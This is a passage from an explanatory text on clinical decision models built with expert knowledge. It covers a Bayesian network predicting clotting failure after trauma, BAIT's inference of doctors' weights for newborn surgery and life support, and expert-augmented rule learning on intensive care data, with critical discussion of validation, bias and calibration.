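Before the team could learn any probabilities, it had to decide which of the 600 patients had the condition. It labelled each patient both by a simple cut-off, a clotting ratio above 1.2, and by an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which used all the recorded findings and the surgeons' arrows. The algorithm starts with provisional probabilities, estimates how likely each patient is to have the condition, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats both steps until the probabilities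 settle.

The two labels disagreed for 27 patients, and another ten had no label. Three experts reviewed these patients, along with 17 whose labels agreed, without seeing either label. They could consult all the clinical information, including notes that a computer could not read. The experts overturned the cut-off's label for only nine patients, changing six from affected to unaffected. They therefore upheld the laboratory test in most of the disagreements, despite its faults. The review was still worth doing because it covered just 9% of the 600 patients and corrected nine labels, a fairly large number given that about a tenth of the patients had the condition.

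Hypoperfusion took more work. The experts had to review 188 patients, mostly because the cut-offs and the algorithm disagreed about 114 of them.

### Reviewing the network's apparent mistakes

The team then trained the network and tested it by cross-validation, in which each patient's prediction comes from a model trained on other patients. The AUC was 0.90. A clinician read the notes of 108 patients for whom the network seemed to be wrong, either because they had the condition but a predicted risk below 10%, or because they didn't have it but their predicted risk was higher. The clinician judged the network right in 37 cases, about a third.

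This figure is hard to interpret because many of the 108 predictions were not mistakes. Forty of them were risks of 10 to 20% for patients who turned out to be unaffected. Of the 46 patients with a predicted risk in that range, six (13%) had the condition, which is what a well-calibrated model should produce. The higher predictions are more informative. The network gave 31 unaffected patients a risk of at least 30%, and the clinician agreed with it about 21 of them.

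Some of these patients had normal test results on arrival and abnormal ones in a second set soon afterwards. The network had predicted a high risk for them because they were badly injured and short of blood, and a doctor would want that warning. When the team counted them as affected, the AUC rose to 0.92, and specificity at 90% sensitivity rose from 71% to 79%.

Part of this gain may come from which patients were reviewed. The clinician reviewed patients whose predictions seemed too high, and Yet describes no similar search among the 440 patients with a low predicted risk and no recorded clotting failure. If any of them developed the condition later, they should have counted against the network.

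Other disagreements exposed faults in the diagram. The first version also predicted death, but only from bleeding and clotting failure, so it missed many patients who died of head injuries. Death was therefore a misleading outcome for this network, even though it is the least ambiguous entry in a patient's record. The team added an arrow from head injury to death, and the AUC for deaths rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

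The team could not repair every fault. Of the 12 patients who had clotting failure and a predicted risk below 10%, nine had severe head injuries, which seem to upset clotting through a different mechanism. The clinicians already knew about this mechanism but learned only from the review that it mattered for the network. They recorded it as a limit on the network's use, and it remained one in the 2021 version, where patients with catastrophic head injuries and no other major injury made up more than 80% of the missed cases. Perkins and colleagues explain that the mechanism is poorly understood, so the experts had little to put into the diagram.

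They also found false alarms among patients who arrived with only minor injuries but very acidic blood after a fight or other extreme exertion during an assault. The network could not distinguish the effects of such exertion from those of bleeding.

### Combining an expert's number with data

The London team took nearly all its probabilities from patient records, but counting patients works badly for rare combinations of causes. If only four patients in the records have a certain combination of injuries, and none of them has clotting failure, the count gives a risk of 0%, which no surgeon would believe. A builder who also has an expert's estimate can combine it with the count.

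The general rule is to treat the estimate as if it came from a stated number of imaginary patients, and then to add the real ones. If the expert's probability is *p*, worth *n* imaginary patients, and *k* of *m* real patients have the event, the new probability is

(np + k) / (n + m)

Suppose an expert puts a risk at 20% and the builder decides that this opinion is worth 50 patients. The opinion then counts as 10 events in 50 imaginary patients. If the hospital records 30 events in 100 real patients, the combined total is 40 events in 150 patients, and the estimate rises from 20% to about 27%.

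The result depends heavily on the weight. The table uses the same estimate and the same 100 real patients. Its last column assumes that 30% of further patients also have the event.

| Weight of the expert's 20% | Estimate after 100 real patients | Real patients needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patients | 29% | 10 |
| 50 patients | 27% | 50 |
| 1,000 patients | 21% | 1,000 |

With a weight of 1,000, the hospital would have to treat 1,000 patients before the estimate moved halfway to the observed rate. If the expert was wrong, doctors would use a poor estimate for years.

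Few experts could say how many patients their opinion is worth, but they can give a range. For an estimate of 20%, a weight of 50 means the expert is 95% sure that the true risk lies between roughly 10% and 32%. A weight of 1,000 narrows the range to between 17.5% and 22.5%, and very few clinicians know a risk that precisely. When the Utrecht team checked its specialists' estimates against records, almost a third fell outside the range that the data supported, so builders should probably start with a low weight. If the weight is too low, however, the estimate follows every chance run of patients. For the four patients without clotting failure, adding an expert's 20% with a weight of ten patients gives 2 events in 14, or 14%, which is more believable than the 0% from those four patients alone.

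### Tests on new patients

Perkins and colleagues trained the final network on 600 patients who came to the Royal London between 2007 and 2011. They tested it on later patients at the same hospital and at one hospital each in Oxford and Cologne. The figures for the 600 come from cross-validation, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Development (600 patients) | Later London patients (373) | Oxford and Cologne (118) |
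|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 71 | 39 | 15 |
| AUC | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.95) | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.99) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.0) |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.15) | 1.30 (0.95 to 1.65) | 1.15 (0.62 to 1.68) |
| Calibration intercept (ideal: 0) | 0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | 0.62 (0.18 to 1.06) | 0.42 (−0.29 to 1.12) |

The network ranked new patients as accurately as the original ones, which is unusual. The Leeds program lost much of its accuracy when it was used elsewhere, and two earlier scores for predicting clotting failure, at their recommended cut-offs, identified fewer than 30% of the affected patients in new groups. Perkins and colleagues partly attribute their network's accuracy on new patients to the medical knowledge in the diagram, which makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns. That is plausible, but the network also had more inputs than the earlier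 scores and used exact values for measurements such as blood pressure, which the scores recorded only as "high" or "low".

Calibration was a little worse. A slope above 1 means the predictions were not extreme enough, and a positive intercept means they tended to be too low. Among the later London patients, both figures suggest that the network understated the danger for those at highest risk. With only fifteen affected patients, the intervals for Oxford and Cologne are so wide that the network could be well or badly calibrated there.

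The reference standard also wasn't entirely independent of the network. The team labelled the new patients by the same method as the old ones, and the algorithm that supplied one of the two labels used some of the same findings as the network. This probably inflated the network's measured performance only slightly, because the cut-off and the algorithm gave different labels for only 47 of all 1,091 patients, and experts who did not know the algorithm's label decided those cases.

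A Bayesian network can also give an answer when some inputs are missing. Without all three blood gas results, the strongest single predictors, the network's AUC in the new patients fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. This made it reasonable to try the network at the roadside, where crews rarely have those results.

### Two air ambulances in 2019

Marsden (2020), in *The Impact of a Bayesian Network for Pre-Hospital Decision-Support after Trauma*, describes a version with 11 inputs for use before the patient reaches hospital. Max Marsden, an army surgeon, tested it with London's Air Ambulance and Air Ambulance Kent, Surrey and Sussex in the first half of 2019. Fifty-one consultants, registrars and paramedics made 184 assessments of 135 patients. Marsden favoured the most severely injured patients because decisions about them are the hardest. Of the 135 patients, 26 had clotting failure.

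Britain's medicines regulator had advised hiding the network's predictions from the crews while they were treating patients, so Marsden interviewed the crews after they returned to base. They recalled how likely they had thought clotting failure was at two points: just after first assessing the patient and at handover to the hospital. Marsden then showed them the network's prediction, which used only facts from the first assessment, and asked for a new estimate.

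| | AUC | Calibration intercept | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians after first assessment | 0.83 | −1.19 | 0.00 |
| Network, with facts from first assessment | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians at hospital handover | 0.87 | −0.93 | 0.18 |
| Clinicians after seeing the network's prediction | 0.88 | −0.79 | 0.27 |

The Brier skill score compares the estimates with giving every patient the average risk. A score of 0 means the estimates are no better than that, and 1 means they are perfect.

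Marsden, Perkins and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction*. After the first assessment, the network ranked patients slightly better than the clinicians did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The network's probabilities were more accurate, because the clinicians overstated the risk considerably. This suggests the network could be useful early on, although the study was too small to show that it ranks patients as well as experts do.

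Seeing the network's prediction improved the clinicians' AUC very little. It had already risen from 0.83 at the first assessment to 0.87 by the handover, as they watched how the patient responded to treatment, and the prediction took it to 0.88. Their probabilities became somewhat more accurate but still overstated the risk. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) system to augment clinical risk prediction*, an earlier conference abstract by Marsden, Perkins and colleagues, compares the 0.88 with the 0.83 and leaves out the unaided 0.87. It concludes that AI can improve human predictions, although most of that improvement came before the clinicians saw the network's output.

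The comparison wasn't quite fair to the network either, because by the handover the clinicians had up-to-date information and it did not. A fairer test would show clinicians the prediction straight after the first assessment, when they know least.

Marsden had calculated that the study needed 425 patients, 85 of them with clotting failure, but did not expect to reach that number. The interviews also relied on memory, and events on the way to hospital may have changed how the clinicians remembered their first impression.

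The reference standard was also weaker than in the earlier tests. For 95 of the 135 patients, the only usable result was the clotting ratio, the imperfect test that the project was meant to improve on. The test may therefore have been wrong in some of the cases where the network or the clinicians appeared to be.

#### Missing measurements and missed injuries

In an earlier test on the records of 858 patients, the 11-input version had an AUC of 0.92. The fall to 0.87 may be due to chance, but missing inputs could also have contributed. Crews measured lactate in only 15 of the 135 patients, and in only one of them early enough for the first assessment.

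Injuries are also hard to diagnose at the roadside. In a separate group of 177 patients, Marsden compared the air ambulance doctors' diagnoses with the hospital's final ones. The doctors correctly identified 77% of chest injuries, 48% of abdominal injuries and 35% of pelvic injuries. The test on old records had assumed that crews would recognise serious injuries, so it probably overstated how well the network would perform in use.

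#### Predicting blood transfusions

Marsden also used the network to predict which patients would receive blood within four hours of the injury. It ranked them as well as the clinicians did after the first assessment, with an AUC of 0.89 for both, but its probabilities were far too low.

The likely reason is that transfusion depends on a doctor's decision. The network was trained on patients treated between 2008 and 2013, and Marsden suspects that doctors have since become readier to give blood. The clinicians also had an advantage here, because they had already given blood to 38 of the patients and so were almost certain to be right about them. Marsden suggests that a better network would link the need for blood to hypoperfusion rather than derive it from the risk of clotting failure.

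### No evidence yet about patients' outcomes

The crews never saw a prediction during treatment, so the network could not change what they did. The study therefore can't show whether the network would lead to earlier transfusions, fewer unnecessary ones or fewer deaths. It also doesn't show whether crews would use the network in an emergency, when clinicians may have good reasons to ignore even an accurate model. In the study, a researcher entered the facts and explained the result.

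Marsden thinks the network could be more useful to soldiers or mountain rescuers with less medical training than air ambulance specialists, much as the Leeds program helped junior doctors more than it helped experienced surgeons. This is a guess, because nobody in the study had so little training. Less experienced users might miss more injuries and so give the network poorer information.

The Centre for Trauma Sciences (C4TS) at Queen Mary planned to follow the study with a randomised trial in which clinicians would see the predictions during care, if the results were promising and the regulator agreed. *Our collaboration on pioneering AI research to predict life-threatening bleeding*, Air Ambulance Kent Surrey Sussex's announcement of the 2025 paper, still describes larger trials as future work. No results from such a trial of this network were known as of December 2026.

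Other groups have kept working on the problem with data alone. AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that is also not yet ready for use. Its developers warn that the transfusions recorded in trauma registries reflect clinicians' judgement and each hospital's habits, so a model trained on them may become less accurate when those habits change, as the London network apparently did.

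## BAIT: doctors' weights inferred from choices about hypothetical newborns and intensive care patients

The trauma team had only a poor test for clotting failure, but each patient either had it or didn't. Some medical decisions have no right answer of that kind, such as whether to operate for necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys bowel tissue, mostly in babies born very early. About a third of affected babies reach a point where only an emergency operation could save them. Up to half of those who have it die during or soon after surgery, and most survivors have lasting problems, such as delayed development. Doctors and parents therefore have to choose between surgery and comfort care, which eases the baby's suffering until death.

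Doctors often can't explain exactly how they make such choices. Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) shows them invented patients, records what they would recommend, and uses those recommendations to calculate how much weight they gave each fact. It doesn't ask them for rules, as MYCIN's builders did, or for probabilities. Economists have long used such choice experiments to predict what consumers will do.

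Councyl, a company that grew out of Delft University of Technology, develops and sells BAIT. Two of its co-founders, Caspar Chorus and Nicolaas Heyning, helped write *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the method. The later studies of newborns and of life support also have authors from the company.

### Composing the cases

In real records, the smallest babies often have the worst brain scans. If doctors chose comfort care for them, the records can't show whether size or the scan decided it. An experimenter can separate the two by inventing a small baby with a good scan and a larger one with a poor scan. Suppose these shares of doctors recommend surgery:

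| | Poor brain scan | Good brain scan |
|---|---|---|
| 650 g at birth | 20% | 60% |
| 800 g at birth | 30% | 70% |

A good scan adds 40 percentage points at either weight, and the extra 150 g adds only ten, so the scan counted for more.

Two surgeons and two neonatologists (specialists in newborns) in Groningen chose the 14 factors for the real experiment. The factors included the baby's weight, the brain scan and the parents' wishes, and each had two to four possible values, which allows more than five million combinations. The developers ruled out combinations that don't occur, such as a baby of 1,500 g born at 24 weeks, and used software to pick a small set of cases that would reveal as much as possible about the weights doctors give the factors. A case in which every doctor would operate reveals very little, so most of the cases have to be hard. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's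 Priorities?* (2026), which infers the values of language models from their clinical choices, similarly requires that neither option be better in every respect.

Thirty-five cases are enough only if the model is simple. The newborn models assume that a factor's weight stays the same regardless of the other factors. If doctors considered the parents' wishes only when the scan was unclear, such a model would give those wishes a moderate weight for every baby. Ten Broeke and colleagues note that builders can add combinations of factors, but each combination adds another weight to estimate.

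### From weights to a probability

The model adds up the weighted factors to get a score, *V*, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic formula:

P(surgery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

Here *e* is about 2.718. A score of 0 gives 50%, and the probability approaches 0 or 100% as the score becomes very low or very high. Take three factors, with invented weights and a constant of −3:

| Factor | Values | Weight | This baby | Contribution |
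|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | poor 0, intermediate 1, good 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Circulation | unstable 0, stable with drugs 1, stable without drugs 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Parents' wishes | comfort care 0, in doubt 1, surgery 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The score is −3 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 0.7, which gives a 67% probability of surgery. The probability would be 90% with a good scan and 31% with a poor one. If the scan stayed intermediate but the parents wanted comfort care, it would be 29%.

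To find the weights, the computer starts with provisional ones, calculates how probable they make each choice the doctors made, and adjusts them until the recorded choices as a whole are as probable as possible. BAIT then presents its result for a new patient as a share of colleagues, such as "67% of experts would recommend surgery", and colours each factor green or red to show which way it moved the result.

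### The Dutch newborn study

After a pilot with 15 doctors in Groningen, the team invited all 109 specialists at the Dutch centres that treat these babies. Of these, 62 completed the 35 cases: 45 neonatologists, 16 surgeons and a physician assistant (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023, *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*).

The brain scan result mattered most. Each improvement, from poor to intermediate or from intermediate to good, multiplied the odds of a recommendation to operate by about four. The table gives the six most important factors, with figures from a follow-up paper, *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues, 2025). A factor's importance is the difference made by moving from its worst value to its best, as a share of the total for all 14 factors.

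| Factor | All 62 experts | 17 experts from Groningen |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | 20.5% | 16.2% |
| Birth weight | 12.7% | 15.5% |
| Circulation | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Other conditions present at birth | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| Length of pregnancy | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Parents' wishes | 9.4% | 9.5% |

These percentages depend on the range of values in the cases. Birth weight would have looked less important if the heaviest invented baby had weighed 800 g rather than 1,500 g.

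The baby's sex, its growth since birth and the parents' estimated ability to care for it had no statistically significant effect on the doctors' choices. The team had included sex because some studies found that very premature girls survive more often than boys. The doctors apparently gave this difference no weight, but their choices are not evidence of whether sex affects survival.

Surgeons recommended an operation in 62% of their answers and neonatologists in 57%. Surgeons also gave more weight to the baby's circulation, perhaps because they think first about whether the baby will survive the operation, while neonatologists think more about later disability. At the four centres with the most participants, doctors recommended surgery in between 53% and 63% of their answers, depending on the centre. Van Varsseveld and colleagues warn that one or two doctors could account for the differences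 between centres. Doctors with 5 to 15 years' experience gave the scan more weight than those with longer careers, but this was the only significant difference in about 40 comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

The model's predicted share of doctors choosing surgery was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, though this was on the same cases used to estimate the weights. It predicted individual doctors' choices much less well. Its measure of fit implies that it typically gave a probability of about 60% to the option a doctor chose, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is partly because the cases were meant to be hard, but it also means that these experts often disagreed about the same baby.

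### Continuing or withdrawing life support

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) used the method for adults in intensive care. They invited 75 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed all 25 cases. Of these, 26 were intensive care specialists and 10 were doctors training to become specialists. In each case, the doctors chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

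With three options, the model gives one score to continuing and another to the trial, and fixes the score for withdrawal at 0. An option's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three. As an example, the published weights can be applied to a hypothetical 70-year-old who is not improving, is slightly frail, had a life expectancy of more than five years before this illness, and will probably be left with mild heart trouble and moderate lung trouble. All the other factors are favourable.

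| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, and might accept disability | 67% | 27% | 5% |
| The same, but aged 85 | 40% | 39% | 20% |
| Aged 70, but would probably not accept disability | 22% | 33% | 45% |

The most important factors included age, the patient's or family's values, frailty, and expected heart and lung problems. The trainees gave frailty more weight than the specialists did, and the two hospitals did not differ significantly.

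The most interesting result was that the expected length of stay had no detectable effect on intensive care doctors' choices, even though such doctors had said it would influence them when the team was choosing the factors. An interviewer writing rules from those conversations would probably have included it, so this is good evidence for inferring weights from choices. But Thoral and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that the cases named no disease, so a long stay may have meant little to the doctors.

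The model also gives every 15-year increase in age the same weight, whether from 40 to 55 or from 70 to 85. A more flexible version showed that equal steps did not have quite equal weight for age and several other factors, but the team kept the simpler model because it was easier to interpret.

### Forty real newborns

Invented cases are useful only if doctors decide about them roughly as they do about real patients. Verhoeven and colleagues checked this with the records of 40 babies treated in Groningen between 2012 and 2022. Half had surgery and half received comfort care. Four senior doctors filled in the 14 factors from the records. The team then ran the national model and a model built only from the Groningen experts' choices.

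| | Groningen model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Median output, babies who had surgery | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Median output, babies who had comfort care | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| Cut-off for counting the output as advice to operate | 76% | 89% |
| Agreement with the real decision | 85% | 80% |

Both models gave higher figures to the babies who had surgery, but the cut-offs are very high. According to the national model, about two-thirds of experts would have operated on a typical baby who received comfort care. If any majority counted as advice to operate, that model would have recommended surgery for all 20 babies who had it and for at least 15 of the 20 who didn't, matching at most 25 of the 40 decisions (62.5%). The team chose the cut-offs using these same 40 babies, so agreement could well be lower for new patients.

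Hindsight may also have helped the Groningen model's score, because the four doctors knew how each baby had fared. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced how the doctors read the scans. The model's better score also partly reflects agreement between the hospital's doctors and their own past practice.

At least one model disagreed with the real decision for nine babies. Five of them had received comfort care. The parents wanted this in three cases, and in a fourth they did not want their child to suffer. In the fifth, the parents wanted surgery, but the doctors decided against it because the baby weighed less than 500 g and had a severe infection and a very low platelet count that treatment had not corrected. The model had no factor for the infection or the platelet count. In the other four cases, doctors operated against a model's apparent advice. The parents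 wanted surgery in three of these and were in doubt in the fourth.

So parents seem to influence real decisions more than the experiment suggested. This is plausible, since in the experiment their wishes were one line on a form, while a doctor at the bedside has to talk to the parents. Verhoeven and colleagues considered removing the parents' wishes as a factor or giving them more weight, but kept their modest weight as a compromise.

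They plan a study at several Dutch centres in which doctors will enter the facts about new patients as cases arise. No published study of doctors using BAIT to decide about real patients was known as of December 2026.

### Testing advice that has no agreed right answer

Even perfect agreement with past decisions would not show that those decisions were right. Three of the four babies whose doctors operated against a model's apparent advice died, and the fourth was developing normally at the age of two, apart from minor behavioural difficulties. The deaths do not necessarily count in the model's favour, because parents might reasonably accept a high risk of death for a chance of survival. For babies who received comfort care, nobody can find out what surgery would have achieved.

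Outcome records have so far been little help in checking the doctors' weights. *Surgical outcomes for necrotizing enterocolitis in Dutch infants* (2025) reports that 47.2% of babies born before 26 weeks died within 30 days of the operation, and that no fact known beforehand predicted which ones. This doesn't prove the weights wrong, because the analysis covered only babies whom doctors had already judged fit for surgery, and the brain scan probably matters to doctors more as a sign of later disability than of early death.

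The weight doctors give to a poor scan combines a belief about how likely disability is with a judgement about how bad it would be. Researchers could still test the belief against what happens to children who survive, but no follow-up study can settle the judgement. BAIT, like MYCIN's certainty factors, merges the two into one number. Van Varsseveld and colleagues did this on purpose. They described scans as "good prognosis" rather than by what they showed, because doctors reason that way and because the team wanted to capture moral views. A reader of the output can't tell whether the experts were pessimistic about the child's future or more willing to accept an early death.

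#### Shared bias

If most of the experts overestimate how often a poor scan leads to disability, the model will reproduce their error, as the spinal network did, and show it as the opinion of a large majority. Ten Broeke and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest choosing experts very carefully, using a group large enough that one person's misjudgement has little effect, and having a surgeon and a neonatologist do the cases together. These precautions are sensible against individual mistakes but do much less to correct a mistaken belief that the whole profession holds.

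Their main reply is that BAIT describes what experts *would* do, while guidelines set out what a doctor *should* do, and that hospitals can use both. For necrotizing enterocolitis, however, hospitals may have no guideline to use alongside BAIT. Lahr, van Varsseveld and colleagues (2025) note in *International Comparison of Surgical Management Practices for Necrotizing Enterocolitis in Neonates* that no international, evidence-based guidelines exist for its surgical treatment.

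The developers also propose updating the model with doctors' real decisions, which would keep it current. But if the doctors had followed the model's advice, the model would be learning from its own output, and an old error could look better supported each year.

#### Averaging over disagreement

A figure of 50% may mean that each expert finds the case finely balanced, or that the experts are certain but disagree. Suppose half of them decide only by the brain scan and half only by the parents' wishes. For a baby with a good scan whose parents want comfort care, the first half will all operate and the second half will all refuse. BAIT will show about 50%, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that colleagues are undecided. More elaborate models, which ten Broeke and colleagues mention, can let the weights differ from doctor to doctor, but Thoral and colleagues gave all the doctors in each model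 the same weights.

The percentage also depends on which doctors the builders asked. For one of the 40 babies, support for surgery was 75% in the Groningen model and 91% in the national model. The national panel had almost three neonatologists for every surgeon, and neonatologists were less inclined to operate. A larger panel could reveal such imbalances, and the European Society for Paediatric Research (ESPR, 2023) published an invitation for doctors to join an international version of the experiment.

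The same doctor may also judge the same case differently at different times. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats changeable moral preferences as a problem for methods that infer values from people's answers. Neither the newborn study nor the life support study reports giving a doctor the same case on two different days, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors changing their answers.

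The values of patients and the public count too. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general public was more likely than doctors to choose to withdraw life support, and they recommend checking their model with the public and patients' groups.

### The doctor's moral autonomy

A doctor who sees "91% of experts would operate" may find it hard to recommend anything else. In *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis written with Councyl's support, Yildiz (2021) argues that doctors remain morally autonomous only if they have the responsibility and authority to oversee the decision and the system. Yildiz surveyed users at two hospitals and a consulting firm. Most felt that BAIT respected their autonomy, but they rated the importance of autonomy higher than BAIT's respect for it. The survey had too few respondents to validate the questionnaire, and users can feel independent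 even when the system influences them.

Vierhout (2024) is more critical in a philosophy thesis, *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*. Vierhout argues that BAIT could make moral decisions conservative by leading doctors back to what their colleagues already think, that it could become a way of justifying decisions, and that it leaves out motives that are important but hard to identify. The concern about justification is plausible, because Mian, Metzlar and Hogenhuis (2022), writing for Dutch pharmacists about BAIT models that included one for admitting COVID-19 patients to intensive care, recommend the method to people who are alone or in doubt and want more support for a choice. A doctor in doubt may well benefit from seeing which factors colleagues consider important. But the percentage is not a reason for the choice, and a family could fairly ask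 for one.

Thoral and colleagues concede that BAIT may reinforce majority opinion. They reply that it shows what share of doctors would choose each option, rather than telling anyone what to do, and that doctors must still listen to minority views. This probably helps less than they hope. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five shifted people's judgements even when it came without an argument. The study used a textbook dilemma rather than a patient's case, but it suggests that a percentage given without reasons could also be persuasive.

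The percentage may also sway parents. *Key factors in parental end-of-life decision making for surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (2025) found that doctors' opinions influence what parents want. If a doctor tells hesitant parents that most experts would operate, they may come to favour surgery, and entering their new preference then raises the percentage. In the pilot model, changing the parents' wishes from comfort care to surgery could raise the share of experts in favour from 50% to 90%. Doctors could avoid this by recording the parents' wishes and their own recommendation before anyone looks at the output.

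## Expert-augmented machine learning: clinicians judge rules that a machine found in intensive care data

BAIT's builders estimated its weights without patients' outcomes, so the model can't show when most doctors are wrong. Expert-augmented machine learning starts from outcomes. An algorithm searches past records for patterns and writes them as rules, and clinicians judge how risky each pattern looks. When their judgment differs sharply from the records, the researchers look for the reason.

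### The model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program produced rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

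The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the model did not take this treatment into account, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived only because doctors admitted them.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error but worried about errors it could not see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead because anyone could read and change its weights.

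Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data from 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up the contributions of each variable and a few pairs of variables, each of which can be shown as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and the asthma error was visible in its graph. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that early treatment was again the reason.

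They could repair the model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing information about treatment and retraining the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises keeping a suspect variable during training and editing the result afterwards. If builders removed asthma before training, a related variable such as wheezing could presumably lower the predicted risk in the same misleading way, and nobody would think to look for the error there.

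The usual explanation may also be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain this gap, because all the patients were admitted. The study covers a different illness and only 125 patients with stable asthma, and these figures aren't adjusted for differences such as age. Still, both a strange pattern and a doctor's explanation of it need testing.

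### From decision trees to 126 rules

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed a systematic way to look for such patterns in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. To predict which patients would die in hospital, they used 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. Each case included 17 facts, such as age, heart rate and coma score.

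Their algorithm first built decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. It used boosting, which builds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The algorithm then turned every branch into a rule that a patient either fits or doesn't, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10".

This produced about 2,000 rules, too many to review. LASSO, a form of regression, reduced them to 126 by giving each rule a weight and penalizing the total size of the weights. The penalty sets the weights of less useful rules to zero. For a new patient, the model adds up the weights of the rules that fit and converts the total into a probability with the logistic formula, as BAIT does.

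Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco, each paid $100, then judged the 126 rules on a website. They saw the typical value and range of each variable, both for the patients who fitted the rule and for all patients, but not how many had died. For each rule, they chose one of five answers, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", to describe how fitting the rule would affect a patient's risk. The task took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule, whereas nobody could have reviewed all 24,508 cases. The clinicians also didn't have to state probabilities, a task the oesophageal cancer specialists had found very difficult.

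### The disagreement score

The researchers ranked the rules from 1 (lowest risk) to 126 (highest risk) in two ways, by the share of patients who had died and by the clinicians' average answer. The disagreement score is the difference:

score = rank by data − rank by clinicians

One rule covers patients with a coma score of 8 or less, a heart rate of at least 93, fairly normal kidney results and a reasonable oxygen level. Its score, which is its rank in the data minus the clinicians' rank, was −43. A negative score means the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than its death rate suggested, and a positive score means the opposite.

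Ranks can exaggerate small differences. If 20 rules all have death rates between 10% and 11%, a difference of one percentage point could move a rule 20 places. The score is therefore better for choosing which rules to investigate than for measuring how wrong anyone was. In general, the groups that clinicians considered riskier did have higher death rates.

### What the largest disagreements revealed

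Gennatas and colleagues investigated the rules with the most extreme scores. Four of them show the range of explanations they found:

| Patients covered by the rule | Clinicians' ranking of the risk, compared with the data | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score 8 or less, heart rate at least 93 | 43 places higher | Error in recording the coma score |
| Aged about 75 or over, coma score 14 or 15 | 48 places higher | Clinicians overrated the risk of old age |
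| High urea and bilirubin in the blood | 37 places lower | Clinicians underrated these results |
| High oxygen ratio, fast heart rate | Nearly 40 places lower | Missing oxygen values |

#### Breathing tubes recorded as deep coma

A very low coma score normally means that a patient is deeply unconscious and may well die. But staff could not assess the responses of intubated patients, who had a breathing tube in the windpipe, and the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. Many of them were less ill than their score suggested. Of the patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients.

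The 17 variables did not include intubation, so the model could not tell the two groups apart. The researchers had to use a later release of the database to reconstruct who had been intubated, and the database's maintainers confirmed the coding.

Three other rules with extreme scores combine a reduced coma score with a heart rate that is not very fast. Gennatas and colleagues say that in these cases the clinicians overestimated the risk. But the rules also cover patients with the lowest coma scores, so the same recording error may be partly responsible.

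#### Missing oxygen values as a sign of intubation

The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio means the lungs are working well. The ratio was missing in 54% of cases, and the researchers filled the gaps with the mean, 332.6. This is a common way to handle missing data, but here it hid useful information. Of the patients without a recorded ratio, 94% had no breathing tube, while 60% of those with a recorded ratio had one. A patient with any value other than 332.6 was therefore more likely to have a tube.

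The algorithm set the cut-offs for two rules at about 337 and 342, just above the value filled in for missing ratios. The rules therefore exclude everyone whose ratio was missing, although they appear only to select patients with healthy lungs. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with one. About 60% had a tube, so the death rate for the whole group was roughly 10%. The clinicians had judged the risk from what a high ratio means for the body, and they were about right for the patients without a tube.

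The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both for predicting deaths and for explaining the clinicians' answers. But the model largely used the ratio to detect which patients had breathing tubes, so this overlap isn't proof that it reasoned like a doctor.

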